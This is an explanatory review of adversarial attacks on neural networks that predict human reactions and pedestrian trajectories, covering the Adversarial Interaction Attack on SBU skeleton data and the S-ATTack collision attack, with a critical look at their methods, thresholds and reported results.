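# Adversarial attacks on models that predict human social interactions

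## What do these models predict, and what does it mean to attack one?

Some neural networks use a record of people's recent movements to predict how others will move in response. Animators use them to make virtual characters react to a partner, and engineers want them for robots and self-driving cars, which have to anticipate how the people around them will move. An adversarial attack on such a network is a small, deliberately chosen change to the recorded movement that makes the prediction wrong.

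Attacks of this kind first drew attention in image recognition. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered pixels too slightly for a person to notice and got confident wrong answers from image classifiers. Researchers later attacked models of human interaction. In *Adversarial Interaction Attack*, Koren, Ke and colleagues (2021) targeted models of pairs of people who shake hands, push or punch. In *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021) targeted models of pedestrians who share a pavement or a square.

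### Predicting a reaction

Reaction prediction is the task of computing how one person will move in response to another person's movement. For example, when one person holds out a hand, the other starts to raise an arm before the gesture is complete. The model takes the first person's movement as input and outputs the second person's. The first person is called the actor and the second is called the reactor.

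The input is a skeleton sequence, which records a movement as the 3D positions of body joints in successive frames. Koren and colleagues used the SBU Kinect Interaction Dataset, for which seven participants performed about 300 short exchanges in front of a Microsoft Kinect depth camera. The exchanges are of eight kinds, among them approaching, hugging, shaking hands and kicking. Each person has 15 joints with three coordinates apiece, so one frame of one person is a list of 45 numbers. At every frame *t* the model computes

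f(x₁, …, x_t) = y_t

where x₁ to x_t are the actor's poses so far and y_t is the reactor's pose at that moment, again 45 numbers. No label such as "handshake" or "punch" appears anywhere in the output. Someone has to look at the moving skeleton and supply the word.

Koren and colleagues built two such models by adapting networks that other researchers had designed to classify actions, replacing the final layers so that the networks produced poses instead of labels. One is a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides filters along the sequence and uses only past and present frames. The other, DeepGRU, is a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from frame to frame. Because there were only 300 recordings, the team used each one twice, switching which person was treated as the actor and which as the reactor.

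### Predicting paths through a shared space

In the second scene, two people walk towards each other in a station hall, and each drifts a little to one side well before they meet. A trajectory prediction model forecasts the future positions of people or vehicles from their recent positions, and a joint model does this for everyone in the scene at once. These models represent each person or vehicle as a point on the ground. In Saadatnejad and colleagues' experiments, the input is each pedestrian's *x* and *y* position over the last eight or nine time steps, and the output is each pedestrian's next twelve positions. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) defines the task the same way for road traffic, where each vehicle's record may also include its velocity.

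The hard part of predicting how people move is accounting for their influence on one another. In older models, this influence was specified by hand. The social-force model, for example, treats pedestrians as particles that repel and attract each other, so avoiding a collision is an explicit rule. Social-LSTM, published in 2016, replaced the rule with a learned component. *Recent Deep Learning in Crowd Behaviour Analysis* (2025) describes the model as running one recurrent network (an LSTM) per pedestrian and laying a grid around each of them. A "social pooling" layer gathers the internal states of the neighbours within the grid and feeds the result into that pedestrian's network at the next step. Those states encode how each neighbour has been moving, so the forecast for one person depends on the recent motion of nearby pedestrians.

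Later designs changed how the model combines neighbours. Attention computes a weight for each neighbour, so someone on a crossing path can count for more than someone walking away. Graph networks treat people as nodes and their influence on each other as weighted links. *Learn to Quantify Social Interaction with Constraints for Pedestrian Walking* (2026) describes one of them, Social-STGCNN, which stores the strength of every link in a matrix. The paper also traces the more recent move to transformers, which are networks built almost entirely from attention. *Trustworthy Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction via Pattern-Aware Interaction Modeling* (2025) still lists pooling, graphs and attention as the mainstream methods.

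Almost all of these networks are trained on recordings of real crowds to predict positions close to the true ones. People in the recordings rarely bump into each other, and the designers expect the networks to learn to avoid collisions too, but they learn this imperfectly. *Social LSTM with Dynamic Occupancy Modeling for Realistic Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2025) notes that Social-LSTM sometimes predicts paths on which pedestrians collide, even without an attacker.

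### From forecasting a reaction to generating one

Reaction models have changed a good deal since 2021. *GAN-based Reactive Motion Synthesis with Class-aware Discriminators for Human-human Interaction* (Men, Shum and colleagues, 2021) used the same SBU recordings but trained two networks against each other, one to produce reactions and one to tell them from real ones. For each frame of the reaction, the generator uses attention over time to compute which frames of the actor's movement matter most, which keeps the reaction in step with the action, as when someone dodges a kick.

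*ReGenNet* (2024) brought in diffusion, the method behind many image generators. During training, the designers add random noise to a recorded reaction, and the network learns to recover the original from the noisy version and the actor's motion. To generate a new reaction, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. A mask hides the actor's future frames, so the model has to start reacting to a punch before the frames in which it lands are available. Another training term compares the two bodies' distance and relative orientation with those in the recording. The skeleton is much more detailed than SBU's, with 54 joints, including the jaw, eyeballs and fingers.

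Much of the later work concerns speed and duration. *ARFlow* (2025) learns to map actions directly to reactions. Cen, Pi and colleagues (2025), in *Ready-to-React*, predicted each boxer's next pose from both boxers' past motion. They kept a bout going for 1,800 frames, whereas a GPT-style model broke down after about 200. Geng, Hayder and colleagues (2025), in *ARMFlow*, reported that ReGenNet takes 35 to 78 milliseconds to compute each real-time step, and they cut the procedure to a single pass through the network. Two-person recordings are scarce, so Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReMoGen*, first trained on plentiful single-person motion, then added small modules for reactions to other people and the surrounding scene.

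The inputs have widened as well. *NOUS* (2026) generates a 3D reaction from video. In *Learning Reactive Human Motion Generation from Paired Interaction Data Using Transformer-Based Models* (2026) a person boxes in front of a depth camera and an avatar boxes back in real time. Anwar Beg, Daoudi and Bartolo (2026), in *ModularReactor*, generate first where the reactor stands, then the body, then the hands and, for conversations, the face. Their model is offline, meaning that it needs the actor's complete movement before it starts. That suits film animation but rules out live use. (They count ReGenNet as offline too, although its own paper and Geng and colleagues both describe it as online.)

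The link to robots is now fairly direct. In *Embodiment-Aware Inference-Time Search for Human Reaction Selection in Humanoid Retargeting*, Cao, Hirano and Yamakawa (2026) drew 16 candidate reactions from ReMoGen for each situation, translated them to the body of a humanoid robot and picked the one the robot could best perform. In about 79% of cases, this was not the candidate that scored best as a human movement. Their method works because several different reactions to the same action can all be reasonable, which also makes it harder to say when a model has gone wrong.

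Koren and colleagues tested their attack only on the TCN and DeepGRU, so its success rates may not hold for a diffusion model that produces a different reaction on every run.

### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's input, chosen to make its output wrong. Whoever defines the attack sets the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change allowed to any input value. Saadatnejad and colleagues allowed 0.2 metres per recorded position, reasoning that good systems for locating people already have an average error larger than that.

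An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any large error, while a targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong output. Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access and either sends the model inputs and observes the outputs, or builds the perturbation on a substitute model and hopes it also works on the target. A perturbation transfers if it works on a model other than the one it was made for. The US standards institute NIST keeps a reference list of such terms in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), last revised in March 2025.

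Most of the white-box attacks on interaction models use projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard method. It begins with a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for each input value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss fastest. PGD then repeats one update:

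x_new = Π( x_old + α · sign(gradient) )

Each round moves every input value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original. After tens or hundreds of rounds, the attacker has a high-loss input within the budget. For a targeted attack, the loss measures the distance from the chosen wrong output, so the attacker subtracts the step instead of adding it.

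PGD may not find the worst possible perturbation, because a neural network's loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues checked how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image. The peaks they found were far apart but nearly equal in height, so they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. They tested only small image classifiers, and the conjecture has not been proved for models of movement.

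### When is a movement wrong?

A classifier trained on the eight SBU interactions has eight possible answers, seven of them wrong for any given recording, so an attacker can tell from the label whether the attack worked. A model that outputs movement has no fixed list of answers. It could place the reactor's hand a centimetre from the correct position, a metre away, or anywhere in between, and the same is true of every other joint in every frame.

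The usual error measures reduce this continuum to a single number. For trajectories, the average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between predicted and true positions averaged over the whole forecast, and the final displacement error (FDE) is that distance at the last step. If a forecast is off by 0.1 metres at the first step, 0.2 at the second and so on up to 1.2 metres at the twelfth, its ADE is 0.65 metres and its FDE is 1.2. D-Pool, one of the better pedestrian models that Saadatnejad and colleagues tested, has similar errors on clean data, with an ADE of 0.57 metres and an FDE of 1.23. Work on reactions uses a counterpart to ADE that averages over body joints.

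An untargeted attack can simply increase such an error, but a large error is not necessarily a serious one. A forecast that puts a pedestrian a metre off, on empty pavement, has a worse ADE than one that puts them 30 centimetres off and in someone else's path. Koren and colleagues found the same problem in an earlier attack on models that estimate a quantity from brain signals. That attack forced the output to move at least a set distance from its natural value but did not control where it ended up.

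So the attacker has to define success before starting, and the two groups defined it differently. Saadatnejad and colleagues chose a social failure: the attack succeeds if the model predicts that the attacked pedestrian and a neighbour will come within 0.2 metres of each other. The collision rate is the share of scenes where this happens. Koren and colleagues aimed for a whole target movement, such as a punch, with every frame in the right order. They could not require an exact match, because a tall left-handed person and a short right-handed person punch with very different joint positions. Instead, they set a tolerance around the target and asked human judges how close was close enough. *DTP-Attack* (2026), an attack on vehicle forecasts, describes the same difficulty with continuous outputs and uses two separate goals, changing the predicted driving intention and increasing the prediction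 error.

These choices affect the published success rates, because the same perturbation can count as a failure under a strict tolerance and a success under a loose one. Success rates from papers with different definitions are therefore not comparable.

### How small shifts add up

A perturbation of only a few centimetres can turn one predicted movement into another, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose a model takes as input the depths of 15 joints over 20 frames, 300 numbers in all, and multiplies each by a weight of either 0.02 or −0.02. The sum is the output, which might be how far forward the reactor's hand will reach.

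An attacker who knows the weights shifts every depth by 0.1, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Depth in the SBU data runs from 0 to about 7.8, so each shift is just over 1% of the range. Each shift raises the output by 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, and all 300 together raise it by 0.6.

If a coin toss decides the direction of each shift instead, the individual effects are as large as before, but most of them cancel. The typical total is 0.002 × √300, or about 0.035, and it is as likely to help as to harm. The chosen perturbation is 17 times as effective, even though it moves no single depth any further. Random shifts are unlikely to reproduce it, since only one of the 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns of ups and downs gives the full 0.6.

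Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument in general form. With *n* inputs and an average weight of size *m*, the output can move by ε × *m* × *n*, which grows with the number of inputs while the budget ε stays fixed. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) later supported this with experiments, finding that attacks on classifiers, including targeted ones, needed less distortion as the inputs grew larger.

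Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues thought they were close enough for the summed effect of many small input changes to explain their vulnerability to attack. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured strongly non-linear behaviour even within small perturbations, and more so in the direction of an attack than in a random direction.

Chosen shifts still have a much larger effect than random ones in real models. In tests by Saadatnejad and colleagues, random noise averaging about 0.2 metres raised D-Pool's collision rate from 7.3% to 17.6%, while chosen perturbations averaging about 0.04 metres raised it to 88.0%. The attacker could change only 18 numbers, two coordinates for each of nine positions of one pedestrian. In a linear model with 18 inputs, a chosen shift changes the output by at most about four times as much as a typical random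 shift of the same size. The comparison is rough because a collision either happens or does not, but it suggests that pedestrian models have weaknesses that the combined effect of many small shifts does not explain.

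## How can a handshake be made to draw a punch?

Koren and colleagues started with a recording of someone offering a handshake and a model that normally predicts a hand reaching out in return. They shifted the recorded joints towards or away from the camera by amounts calculated to change the model's prediction, and it predicted a punch instead. They called this method the Adversarial Interaction Attack (AIA).

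AIA is a targeted attack that aims to produce a whole chosen reaction. Earlier attacks on models that output sequences had less specific targets. One attack on text-generating models, which Koren's team cites, forces chosen keywords into the output but leaves their order and position free. Order is essential for movement, because the frames of a punch don't form a punch when shuffled.

### The problem the attacker solves

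Write the recorded movement as X = (x₁, …, x_T), where T is the number of frames, the altered movement as X′ and the target reaction as Y′ = (y′₁, …, y′_T). The attacker looks for the X′ that minimises

Σ_t ‖x′_t − x_t‖_∞

subject to

Σ_t ‖f(x′₁, …, x′_t) − y′_t‖₂ < κ

The first expression is the sum, over all frames in the recording, of the largest change to any single coordinate. The second is the sum of the straight-line distances between the predicted and target poses, where each pose is a point in 45-dimensional space. The tolerance κ (kappa) is the largest total distance at which the output still counts as the target reaction.

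The attacker can take the target reaction from the dataset or make one up. An attacker who only wants a large error can choose any target far from the normal prediction.

In practice, the team used PGD, which keeps the perturbation within a fixed budget ε but does not search for the smallest one. They therefore ran the attack at a range of budgets to see how small a budget would work.

### The loss and the update

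The loss has two terms:

L_adv = L_spatial + λ · L_temporal, with λ = 0.1

The spatial term pulls the output towards the target. Around each target pose the team places a sphere of radius η = κ/T, which is the tolerance per frame, and the term adds up the distances from the predicted poses to the nearest points on their spheres. That is the same as

L_spatial = Σ_t | ‖f(x′₁, …, x′_t) − y′_t‖₂ − η |

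Suppose a recording has 30 frames and κ is 60, so that η is 2. A predicted pose at distance 5 from its target adds 3 to the loss, and a pose at distance 2 adds nothing. A pose at distance 0.5 adds 1.5, so the attack would push it away from the target. This odd behaviour comes from using the surface of a sphere instead of a solid ball. It probably does little harm, because the attacker needs only a recognisable reaction. However, an output with no spatial loss has a total distance of exactly κ, so it strictly fails the original problem's requirement that the distance be less than κ.

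The temporal term is there to keep the altered input natural:

L_temporal = Σ_t ( ‖x′_t − x′_{t−1}‖₂ + ‖x′_t − x′_{t+1}‖₂ )

This term adds up the distance between each altered frame and the frames on either side. A joint that jumps out of place for one frame and returns in the next makes the sum larger, so the attack tends to avoid such jitter. However, the term measures how far the body moves, not how suddenly. If a hand moves 0.3 towards the camera in a single frame, it adds as much to the sum as three steps of 0.1 in the same direction. The actor's real motion also adds to the sum, which is lowest when the body never moves.

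Koren and colleagues compared an altered sequence made with the term to one made without it, plotting both from the side as depth against height. The body's position often changed abruptly from one frame to the next without the term, whereas with it, smaller changes in the same direction came before any large one. The team judged this by eye and reported neither a measure of smoothness nor whether the term made the attack less successful.

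The attack starts from X′₀ = X and repeats the PGD step, with the minus sign of a targeted attack:

X′_{m+1} = Π_{X,ε}( X′_m − α · sign(∇L_adv) )

The team set the step size α to 0.03 and ran 400 rounds. A joint can therefore use up a budget of 0.3 in ten rounds, which leaves 390 for revising the pattern.

The description is not quite detailed enough to repeat the experiment. The team also reports using Adam, an optimiser that adjusts its own step sizes, with a learning rate of 0.001. At that rate, Adam moves a value by roughly 0.001 per round, or about 0.4 over 400 rounds, which is less than the largest budget they tested. They also say they used Adam to "maximize" the loss, but their equations minimise it. Anyone repeating the work would have to guess how the two procedures fit together.

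### Working forwards only

The model uses only past and present frames, so changing frame 10 can affect the predictions for frame 10 onward but not those for frames 1 to 9.

The attacker has very little control at the start, because only the first altered frame can influence the first predicted frame, whereas the whole altered recording can influence the last one. Early changes also feed into every later prediction, so a shift in frame 3 that helps to start the reactor's arm moving may hinder the attack in later frames. PGD accounts for this because the gradient for frame 3 adds up that frame's effects on the errors in frame 3 and all later frames, which makes each shift a compromise among them.

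Yun, Honorio and colleagues introduced the SBU dataset in *Two-person Interaction Detection Using Body-Pose Features and Multiple Instance Learning*, and they report that each clip begins roughly from a standing pose. A reactor who is about to punch therefore looks much like one who is about to shake hands in the opening frames. This makes the start of the attack easier than it might be, because the attacker has the least control in those frames but also the least to change.

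The same calculation requires the actor's complete movement. The gradient includes errors up to the last frame, so the shift in the first frame depends on what the actor does in the last one. An attacker with a finished recording already has the whole movement, but one altering a movement in progress would need to know the rest of it beforehand.

The team altered only depth, which left 15 adjustable numbers per frame to control 45 output coordinates. A two-second clip at 15 frames per second therefore has 450 adjustable inputs and 1,350 outputs. In general, no setting of 450 numbers can exactly reproduce an arbitrary list of 1,350. Without the tolerance κ, which also allows for tall or left-handed people, most targets would therefore be out of reach.

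### The recordings and the two models

Yun and colleagues made the dataset to help computers recognise what two people are doing, not to predict reactions. They filmed it in one laboratory, in 21 sets. In each set, one pair of people performed all eight interactions once or twice. Software then estimated joint positions from the depth images, but it often lost track of them during fast movements or when one body hid part of the other. In some clips an arm stays in place when it should move, and the tracking is especially poor in hugs.

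Several of the interactions also look alike. People who shake hands and people who exchange an object both extend an arm and withdraw it, and a push can look like a punch. Yun and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the interaction from a window of about 0.2 seconds. It was right 49.7% of the time when its input was the raw positions of all 30 joints. Its accuracy rose to 79.3% when the input was instead the distances between joints, both within each body and between the two bodies. The reaction models' input doesn't include the distance between the two people, because it consists of only one person's raw joint positions.

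Koren and colleagues held out four of the 21 sets for testing. Sets average about 14 recordings, so the test data has fewer than 60, each used from both sides. Only seven people appear across all the sets, so the people in the test recordings also appear in the training data. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the models or the attack would do with strangers.

The TCN had ten hidden layers of 256 units. *DeepGRU* (2018), the paper that introduced the recurrent model, reports 95.7% accuracy at classifying the SBU interactions. The original network used attention to give more weight to the most informative frames of a finished sequence. Koren's team replaced the attention and classification parts with a single linear layer.

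The original DeepGRU training also included random scaling, random shifts and synthetic extra sequences to prevent overfitting, in which a network learns its training recordings too closely and does badly on others. Koren's team describes only doubling the data by swapping roles, followed by 1,000 passes through the training set. They do not report either model's error on unaltered test recordings, so it is hard to tell how well the models predicted reactions without an attack. A model that already does badly on new recordings may be easier to steer.

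### Success and transfer

The team built eight sets of targets, one for each kind of interaction, and tried to change the prediction for every test recording to match each target in turn. They said they altered only depth because changes along one axis are easier to draw, and because an attack that works with one axis should also work when the attacker can use all three.

The second argument is sound, but a given budget is also a smaller fraction of the range for depth than for *x* or *y*. A shift of 0.3 is just under 4% of the depth range, but it would be 30% of the range of *x* or *y*, which both run from 0 to 1.

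In the white-box setting, Koren and colleagues report that the attack had a 100% success rate on almost all target sets for both models. It needed a budget of 0.225 to 0.3 against DeepGRU and 0.375 to 0.45 against the TCN.

They then tested transfer by feeding each model the sequences made for the other. At budgets of 0.375 to 0.45, sequences made for the TCN fooled DeepGRU more than 80% of the time for almost all targets. But sequences made for DeepGRU fooled the TCN only about 30% of the time on average, whatever the budget.

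The team suspects that convolutional layers are harder to fool than recurrent ones, because a perturbation made for the TCN has to overcome features that play no part in the DeepGRU attack. They left testing this for later work. The budgets may also be part of the explanation. A perturbation of 0.375 to 0.45 is well above what DeepGRU needs when the attacker has full access, so it might work on DeepGRU even if it is poorly aimed.

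The flat 30% is harder to interpret. If the perturbations caused these successes, a larger budget should normally raise the rate. One would expect the same rate at every budget if some of the TCN's predictions were within the tolerance from the start. That is quite possible, because the team applied every target to every test recording, and in roughly one attempt in eight the target was the same kind of interaction as the recording. The team does not discuss how often unaltered recordings already pass the test, so part of the 30%, and a smaller part of the 80%, could have nothing to do with transfer.

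### Three imagined encounters

Koren and colleagues illustrate the attack with three case studies. In each, the movements are real recordings and the altered prediction is a real model output, but the setting is invented and no robot took part.

In the first scenario, a visitor to an exhibition offers to shake hands with a robot, and it punches them in the face. The team attributes the punch to the fact that "the participant's body does not stay straight". The visitor isn't trying to attack anything and wiggles in the wrong pattern by chance, which the team considers extremely unlikely.

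In the second case, intruders break into a secret agency guarded by robots. They know how to move so that a guard's model predicts a handshake when it should predict a punch.

In the third example, a transport company uses robots to check tickets in first class. A passenger without the right ticket alters their movement so that the robot stays where it is instead of coming over, and might even get it to walk away.

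How Koren's team prepared the data matters for all three explanations. In every clip, Yun and colleagues labelled one person as active and the other as inactive, for instance the person punching and the person being punched. So in these recordings, the person being punched does not punch back. But Koren's team trained the models from both sides of each recording, so in half of the punching examples the model had to predict the puncher's movement from that of the person being hit. A model trained this way can output a punch when the person in its input moves like someone being punched.

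This suggests that in the first case the attack may have given the handshake some features of a body recoiling from a blow, which would fit the remark about the visitor's posture. The team did not check this. If so, the model had learned which movements occur together in the recordings but not which movement provokes which, and the phrase "misinterpreting an intention" in the paper's title credits it with too much understanding.

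The second story fits the data less well. No one in the training recordings fights back as the guard does. When one person punches, the partner gets hit. The model's original prediction of a punch presumably came from the swapped examples, in which case the "intruder" in the recording was the one being punched.

In the ticket story, the input is probably nearly motionless. Koren and colleagues note that in the approaching and departing clips, one person moves while the other stands still throughout. Someone standing still gives a model few clues about whether a partner is coming or going, so a small change to the input may be enough to switch the prediction.

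### When does the output count as a punch?

All the success rates depend on the threshold κ. To set it, the team showed 82 computer science staff and students the outputs for five of the eight targets. Each target had a row of six sequences, made with budgets from 0.075 to 0.45 and arranged from left to right by increasing budget. The judges picked the leftmost sequence in which they could recognise the target reaction. The team then set the threshold for each of these reactions to the distance between the target and the sequence chosen most often.

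| Target reaction | Answers recorded | Budget chosen most often | Judges who chose it | Threshold κ | Distance to target at ε = 0.075 | Distance to target at ε = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handshaking | 78 | 0.225 | 44 | 79.52 | 90.90 | 35.03 |
| Punching | 82 | 0.075 | 58 | 52.04 | 52.04 | 34.91 |
| Kicking | 82 | 0.15 | 71 | 93.17 | 100.61 | 35.36 |
| Departing | 56 | 0.225 | 26 | 71.77 | 85.03 | 32.70 |
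| Pushing | 79 | 0.375 | 49 | 22.77 | 28.66 | 21.31 |

The last two columns give the best evidence that the perturbations steer the output towards the chosen movement, because they do not depend on any threshold. As the budget grew from 0.075 to 0.45, the distance to the target fell by more than 60% for handshaking, kicking and departing, by a third for punching, and by a quarter for pushing.

The thresholds are much less reliable. Only two of the five rows have 82 answers. The row for departing has 56, and the team does not explain why the other 26 are missing. Perhaps those judges could not see anyone departing in any of the six sequences. If so, as many people rejected the whole row as picked the winning sequence.

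Each judge picked the first sequence they recognised, so the table also shows what share of them would have accepted an output right at the threshold. Among those who answered, the share is about 94% for pushing, 90% for kicking, 71% for punching, 63% for handshaking and 59% for departing. An attack that just passes the test for departing may therefore fail to convince about four in ten observers.

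The thresholds differ by a factor of four, from about 23 to about 93, and a small distance did not guarantee that judges would recognise the movement. At the smallest budget, the output for pushing was within 28.66 of its target, closer than the threshold for any of the other reactions, yet only six judges saw a push in it. The winning kick was more than three times as far from its target, and 71 of the 82 judges picked it. Only three had picked the first sequence in that row, although the distance fell by just 7% from that sequence to the second, winning one.

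The scale of the axes may be part of the problem. Depth takes much larger values than *x* and *y*, so it dominates the distance. If two people face each other across the camera's view, an arm reaching out for a handshake moves mostly along *x*, by a fraction of 1. Placing the reactor half a step too close to the camera could therefore add more to the distance than failing to move the arm at all.

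Clip length also matters because the threshold applies to the total error over all frames, so a short clip can pass with larger errors per frame than a long one. With a threshold of 60 and a clip of 30 frames, the error can average 2 per frame. If that error lies entirely in depth and is spread evenly over the 15 joints, each joint can be about 0.5 away from its target in every frame, which is more than the largest change the attacker was allowed to make to the input.

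The judges also knew what they were looking for. Nobody asked them to describe a sequence without a hint, and the row did not include the prediction for the unaltered recording. This is a particular problem for punching, where 58 judges chose the first sequence and might have seen a punch even without an attack.

The team ran no survey for the remaining three reactions (approaching, hugging and exchanging objects). It used the average of the five thresholds, about 64, and expected this average to apply to all three. There is little reason to think it does, because the five thresholds differ widely.

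The choice of κ is also circular. The loss depends on κ through the radius η, so the team needed a value of η to produce the sequences from which the judges determined κ. They do not state this value, but it was probably small or zero, because the distances in the table go far below the final thresholds.

### How far did the joints move?

For Koren and colleagues, an attack succeeds only if the output is recognisable as the target and the altered input looks enough like the original to escape notice. The judges assessed only the output. No one was asked whether the altered handshake still looked like a handshake, so the only test of the input was the budget ε.

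The team describes the changes as small, 2% to 5% of the natural input, but budgets of 0.225 to 0.45 are 2.9% to 5.8% of the full depth range. The larger problem is that the depth range covers the space in front of the camera, and a person takes up only a small part of it. Changes to a handshake should be judged by how far the hand and shoulder moved relative to the size of a body.

How far an attack can move a joint depends on the units. *DeepGRU* notes that the joint values in the SBU data are normalised and that the dataset includes equations for converting them to metric coordinates. If the top of the depth scale, 7.8125, stands for 10 metres, then one unit is 1.28 metres. A budget of 0.3, enough for nearly every target on DeepGRU, would let each joint move about 38 centimetres towards or away from the camera. The top of the TCN's range, 0.45, would allow about 58 centimetres, and the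 smallest budget in the survey, 0.075, would allow almost 10. The 10-metre figure is unconfirmed, but if the depths were already in metres, 0.3 would still be 30 centimetres.

A shift of 38 centimetres moves a hand by about half the length of an arm. Neighbouring joints can also shift in opposite directions, so an elbow and a wrist could end up as much as 77 centimetres further apart in depth. The loss has no term that keeps the forearm the same length, and the team left physical constraints on the body for future work.

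The budget sets only the maximum shift, so the actual shifts may have been smaller, and the team does not report their average size. But PGD moves every value by the full step in each round, which tends to push many of them to the limit.

The viewing angle can hide much of the perturbation. When a joint moves straight along the camera's line of sight, its position in the picture does not change, so an altered skeleton drawn from the front would look almost untouched. That may be one reason the team showed the perturbation from the side, where someone standing beside the actor would also see it.

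The experiment also lacks a comparison with noise. The skeletons in the dataset already contain tracking errors, some large, and the models were trained on this data. The team did not measure those errors or try random shifts of the same size as the adversarial ones. Random shifts would be unlikely to produce a whole kick or handshake, but the thresholds were loose enough to make this worth checking.

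The experiment gives good evidence that someone who can rewrite the depth data and has full access to the model can move these two networks' predictions much closer to a chosen reaction. It gives much weaker evidence that the change to the data would go unnoticed, and no evidence that a person could produce that change by moving differently.

A brief search found no repeat of the attack on newer reaction models. Diffusion models would need a different procedure because their reactions vary from run to run. The attacker would have to make a punch likely across many random starting points, instead of steering a single fixed output, and would have to measure success in a way that counts more than one kind of punch.

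## How can one pedestrian's steps upset the forecast for a crowd?

Koren and colleagues' models predict the movement of one person, so the attacker only has to choose which movement to aim for. In a crowd, the attacker also has to choose who will collide with whom, and when. Saadatnejad and colleagues built that choice into their attack, S-ATTack (short for "socially-attended attack"). It alters only one walker's recorded path and searches for a forecast in which that walker comes within 0.2 metres of a neighbour.

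When a model predicts pedestrians' paths jointly, changing one pedestrian's recorded steps can shift the neighbours' predicted paths as well as that pedestrian's own. If the model has learned to predict paths that avoid collisions, the neighbours' paths will tend to bend away from the altered one, and the attack has to overcome this tendency.

### A matrix of distances

Call the attacked walker person 0 and the neighbours 1 to N. The perturbation R is a list of small shifts in *x* and *y*, one pair for each of the walker's recorded positions. For any R, the attacker can run the model and compute

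d_jt(R) = ‖ŷ_0t − ŷ_jt‖₂

where ŷ_jt is the predicted position of person *j* at future step *t*. These distances form a matrix with one row per neighbour and one column per step. With five neighbours and twelve steps, it has 60 entries, and the attack succeeds if any one of them falls below 0.2.

PGD needs a single number to reduce, so the attacker has to combine the 60 entries somehow. The team compared three ways of doing this. In simplified form, the first loss is the average of all the distances:

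L_equal = (1/NT) Σ_j Σ_t d_jt(R)

Here T is the number of future steps. This loss weights every person and every moment equally, which is a problem when the walker has people on both sides. If the walker is midway between two neighbours, each a metre away, moving towards one increases the distance to the other by the same amount. The average stays the same, so it gives the attack no direction. The average can also fall because distant people come slightly closer, which doesn't help cause a collision.

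The next loss, which the team calls hard attention, uses only the nearest neighbour at the nearest moment:

L_nearest = min over j, t of d_jt(R)

This gives the attack a definite target, but the shortest distance may be hard to reduce. The last loss, soft attention, gives every entry a weight:

L_learned = Σ_j Σ_t w_jt · d_jt(R), with all w_jt ≥ 0 and Σ_j Σ_t w_jt = 1

The attack adjusts the weights and the perturbation together for each separate scene. If the weights start evenly spread, the perturbation at first responds to many possible collisions. As some distances shrink faster than others, the weights can shift towards them, until the attack concentrates on a single neighbour and moment.

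In this simplified form, hard and soft attention have the same best possible value. For any perturbation, the weighted sum is lowest when all the weight is on the smallest distance, so its lowest value equals that distance. Soft attention therefore helps by changing how the search proceeds, making it less likely to get stuck on a poor target.

### Why the nearest neighbour may be the wrong target

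In an invented scene with three future steps, the attacked walker has two neighbours, Anna on the left and Ben on the right. Shifting the walker's recorded path to the left brings the walker's forecast closer to Anna, and shifting it to the right brings the forecast closer to Ben. The model is assumed to respond in proportion to the shift.

| Neighbour and step | Predicted distance | Reduction per centimetre of shift | Shift needed to reach 0.2 m |
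|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, step 1 | 0.9 m | 1 cm | 70 cm |
| Anna, step 2 | 0.7 m | 2 cm | 25 cm |
| Anna, step 3 | 0.8 m | 2 cm | 30 cm |
| Ben, step 1 | 2.0 m | 2 cm | 90 cm |
| Ben, step 2 | 1.5 m | 5 cm | 26 cm |
| Ben, step 3 | 1.0 m | 10 cm | 8 cm |

The walker's predicted path comes closest to Anna at step 2, but the model moves her predicted path aside as the walker's path approaches, so the gap closes slowly. An attack aimed at this point shifts the walker's recorded steps left to the 20-centimetre limit and still leaves the two 0.3 metres apart. Ben is further away at every step, but a shift of just over 8 centimetres to the right makes the model predict a collision with him at step 3.

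Soft attention can find this collision. With equal weights, a shift of one centimetre to the right reduces Ben's three distances by a total of 17 centimetres and increases Anna's by 5, so the attack starts towards Ben. After a shift of 5 centimetres, his distance at step 3 is 0.5 metres, the smallest in the matrix, and the weights can concentrate on it. Averaging would also start in the right direction in this scene, but with twenty neighbours its direction would depend on all of them, including people too far away to hit.

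### Results on six models

The team attacked six models, moving each recorded position by at most 0.2 metres. Four of the models used TrajNet++, a benchmark from *Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds* (2020) made up largely of scenes in which people interact. Its real recordings include ETH and UCY, two standard collections of pedestrian paths seen from above, and WildTrack, which covers a dense crowd. The other two models were Social-STGCNN, which used ETH and UCY, and PECNet, which used the Stanford Drone Dataset, filmed over a university campus.

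| Model | How it works | Collision rate before | Collision rate after | Average change to each position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-LSTM | Pools the neighbours' internal states | 7.8% | 89.8% | 3.1 cm |
| Social Attention | Weights neighbours by attention | 9.4% | 86.4% | 5.7 cm |
| Social-GAN | Trains a generator against a second network | 13.9% | 85.0% | 3.4 cm |
| D-Pool | Pools relative positions and velocities | 7.3% | 88.0% | 4.2 cm |
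| Social-STGCNN | Links people in a graph | 16.3% | 59.1% | 11 cm |
| PECNet | Predicts the end point first, then the path | 15.0% | 64.9% | 7.1 cm |

On the TrajNet++ models, the attack produced a collision in at least 85% of scenes, with average changes of 3 to 6 centimetres. It succeeded less often on Social-STGCNN and PECNet, even with larger changes, although these two models predicted the most collisions before the attack.

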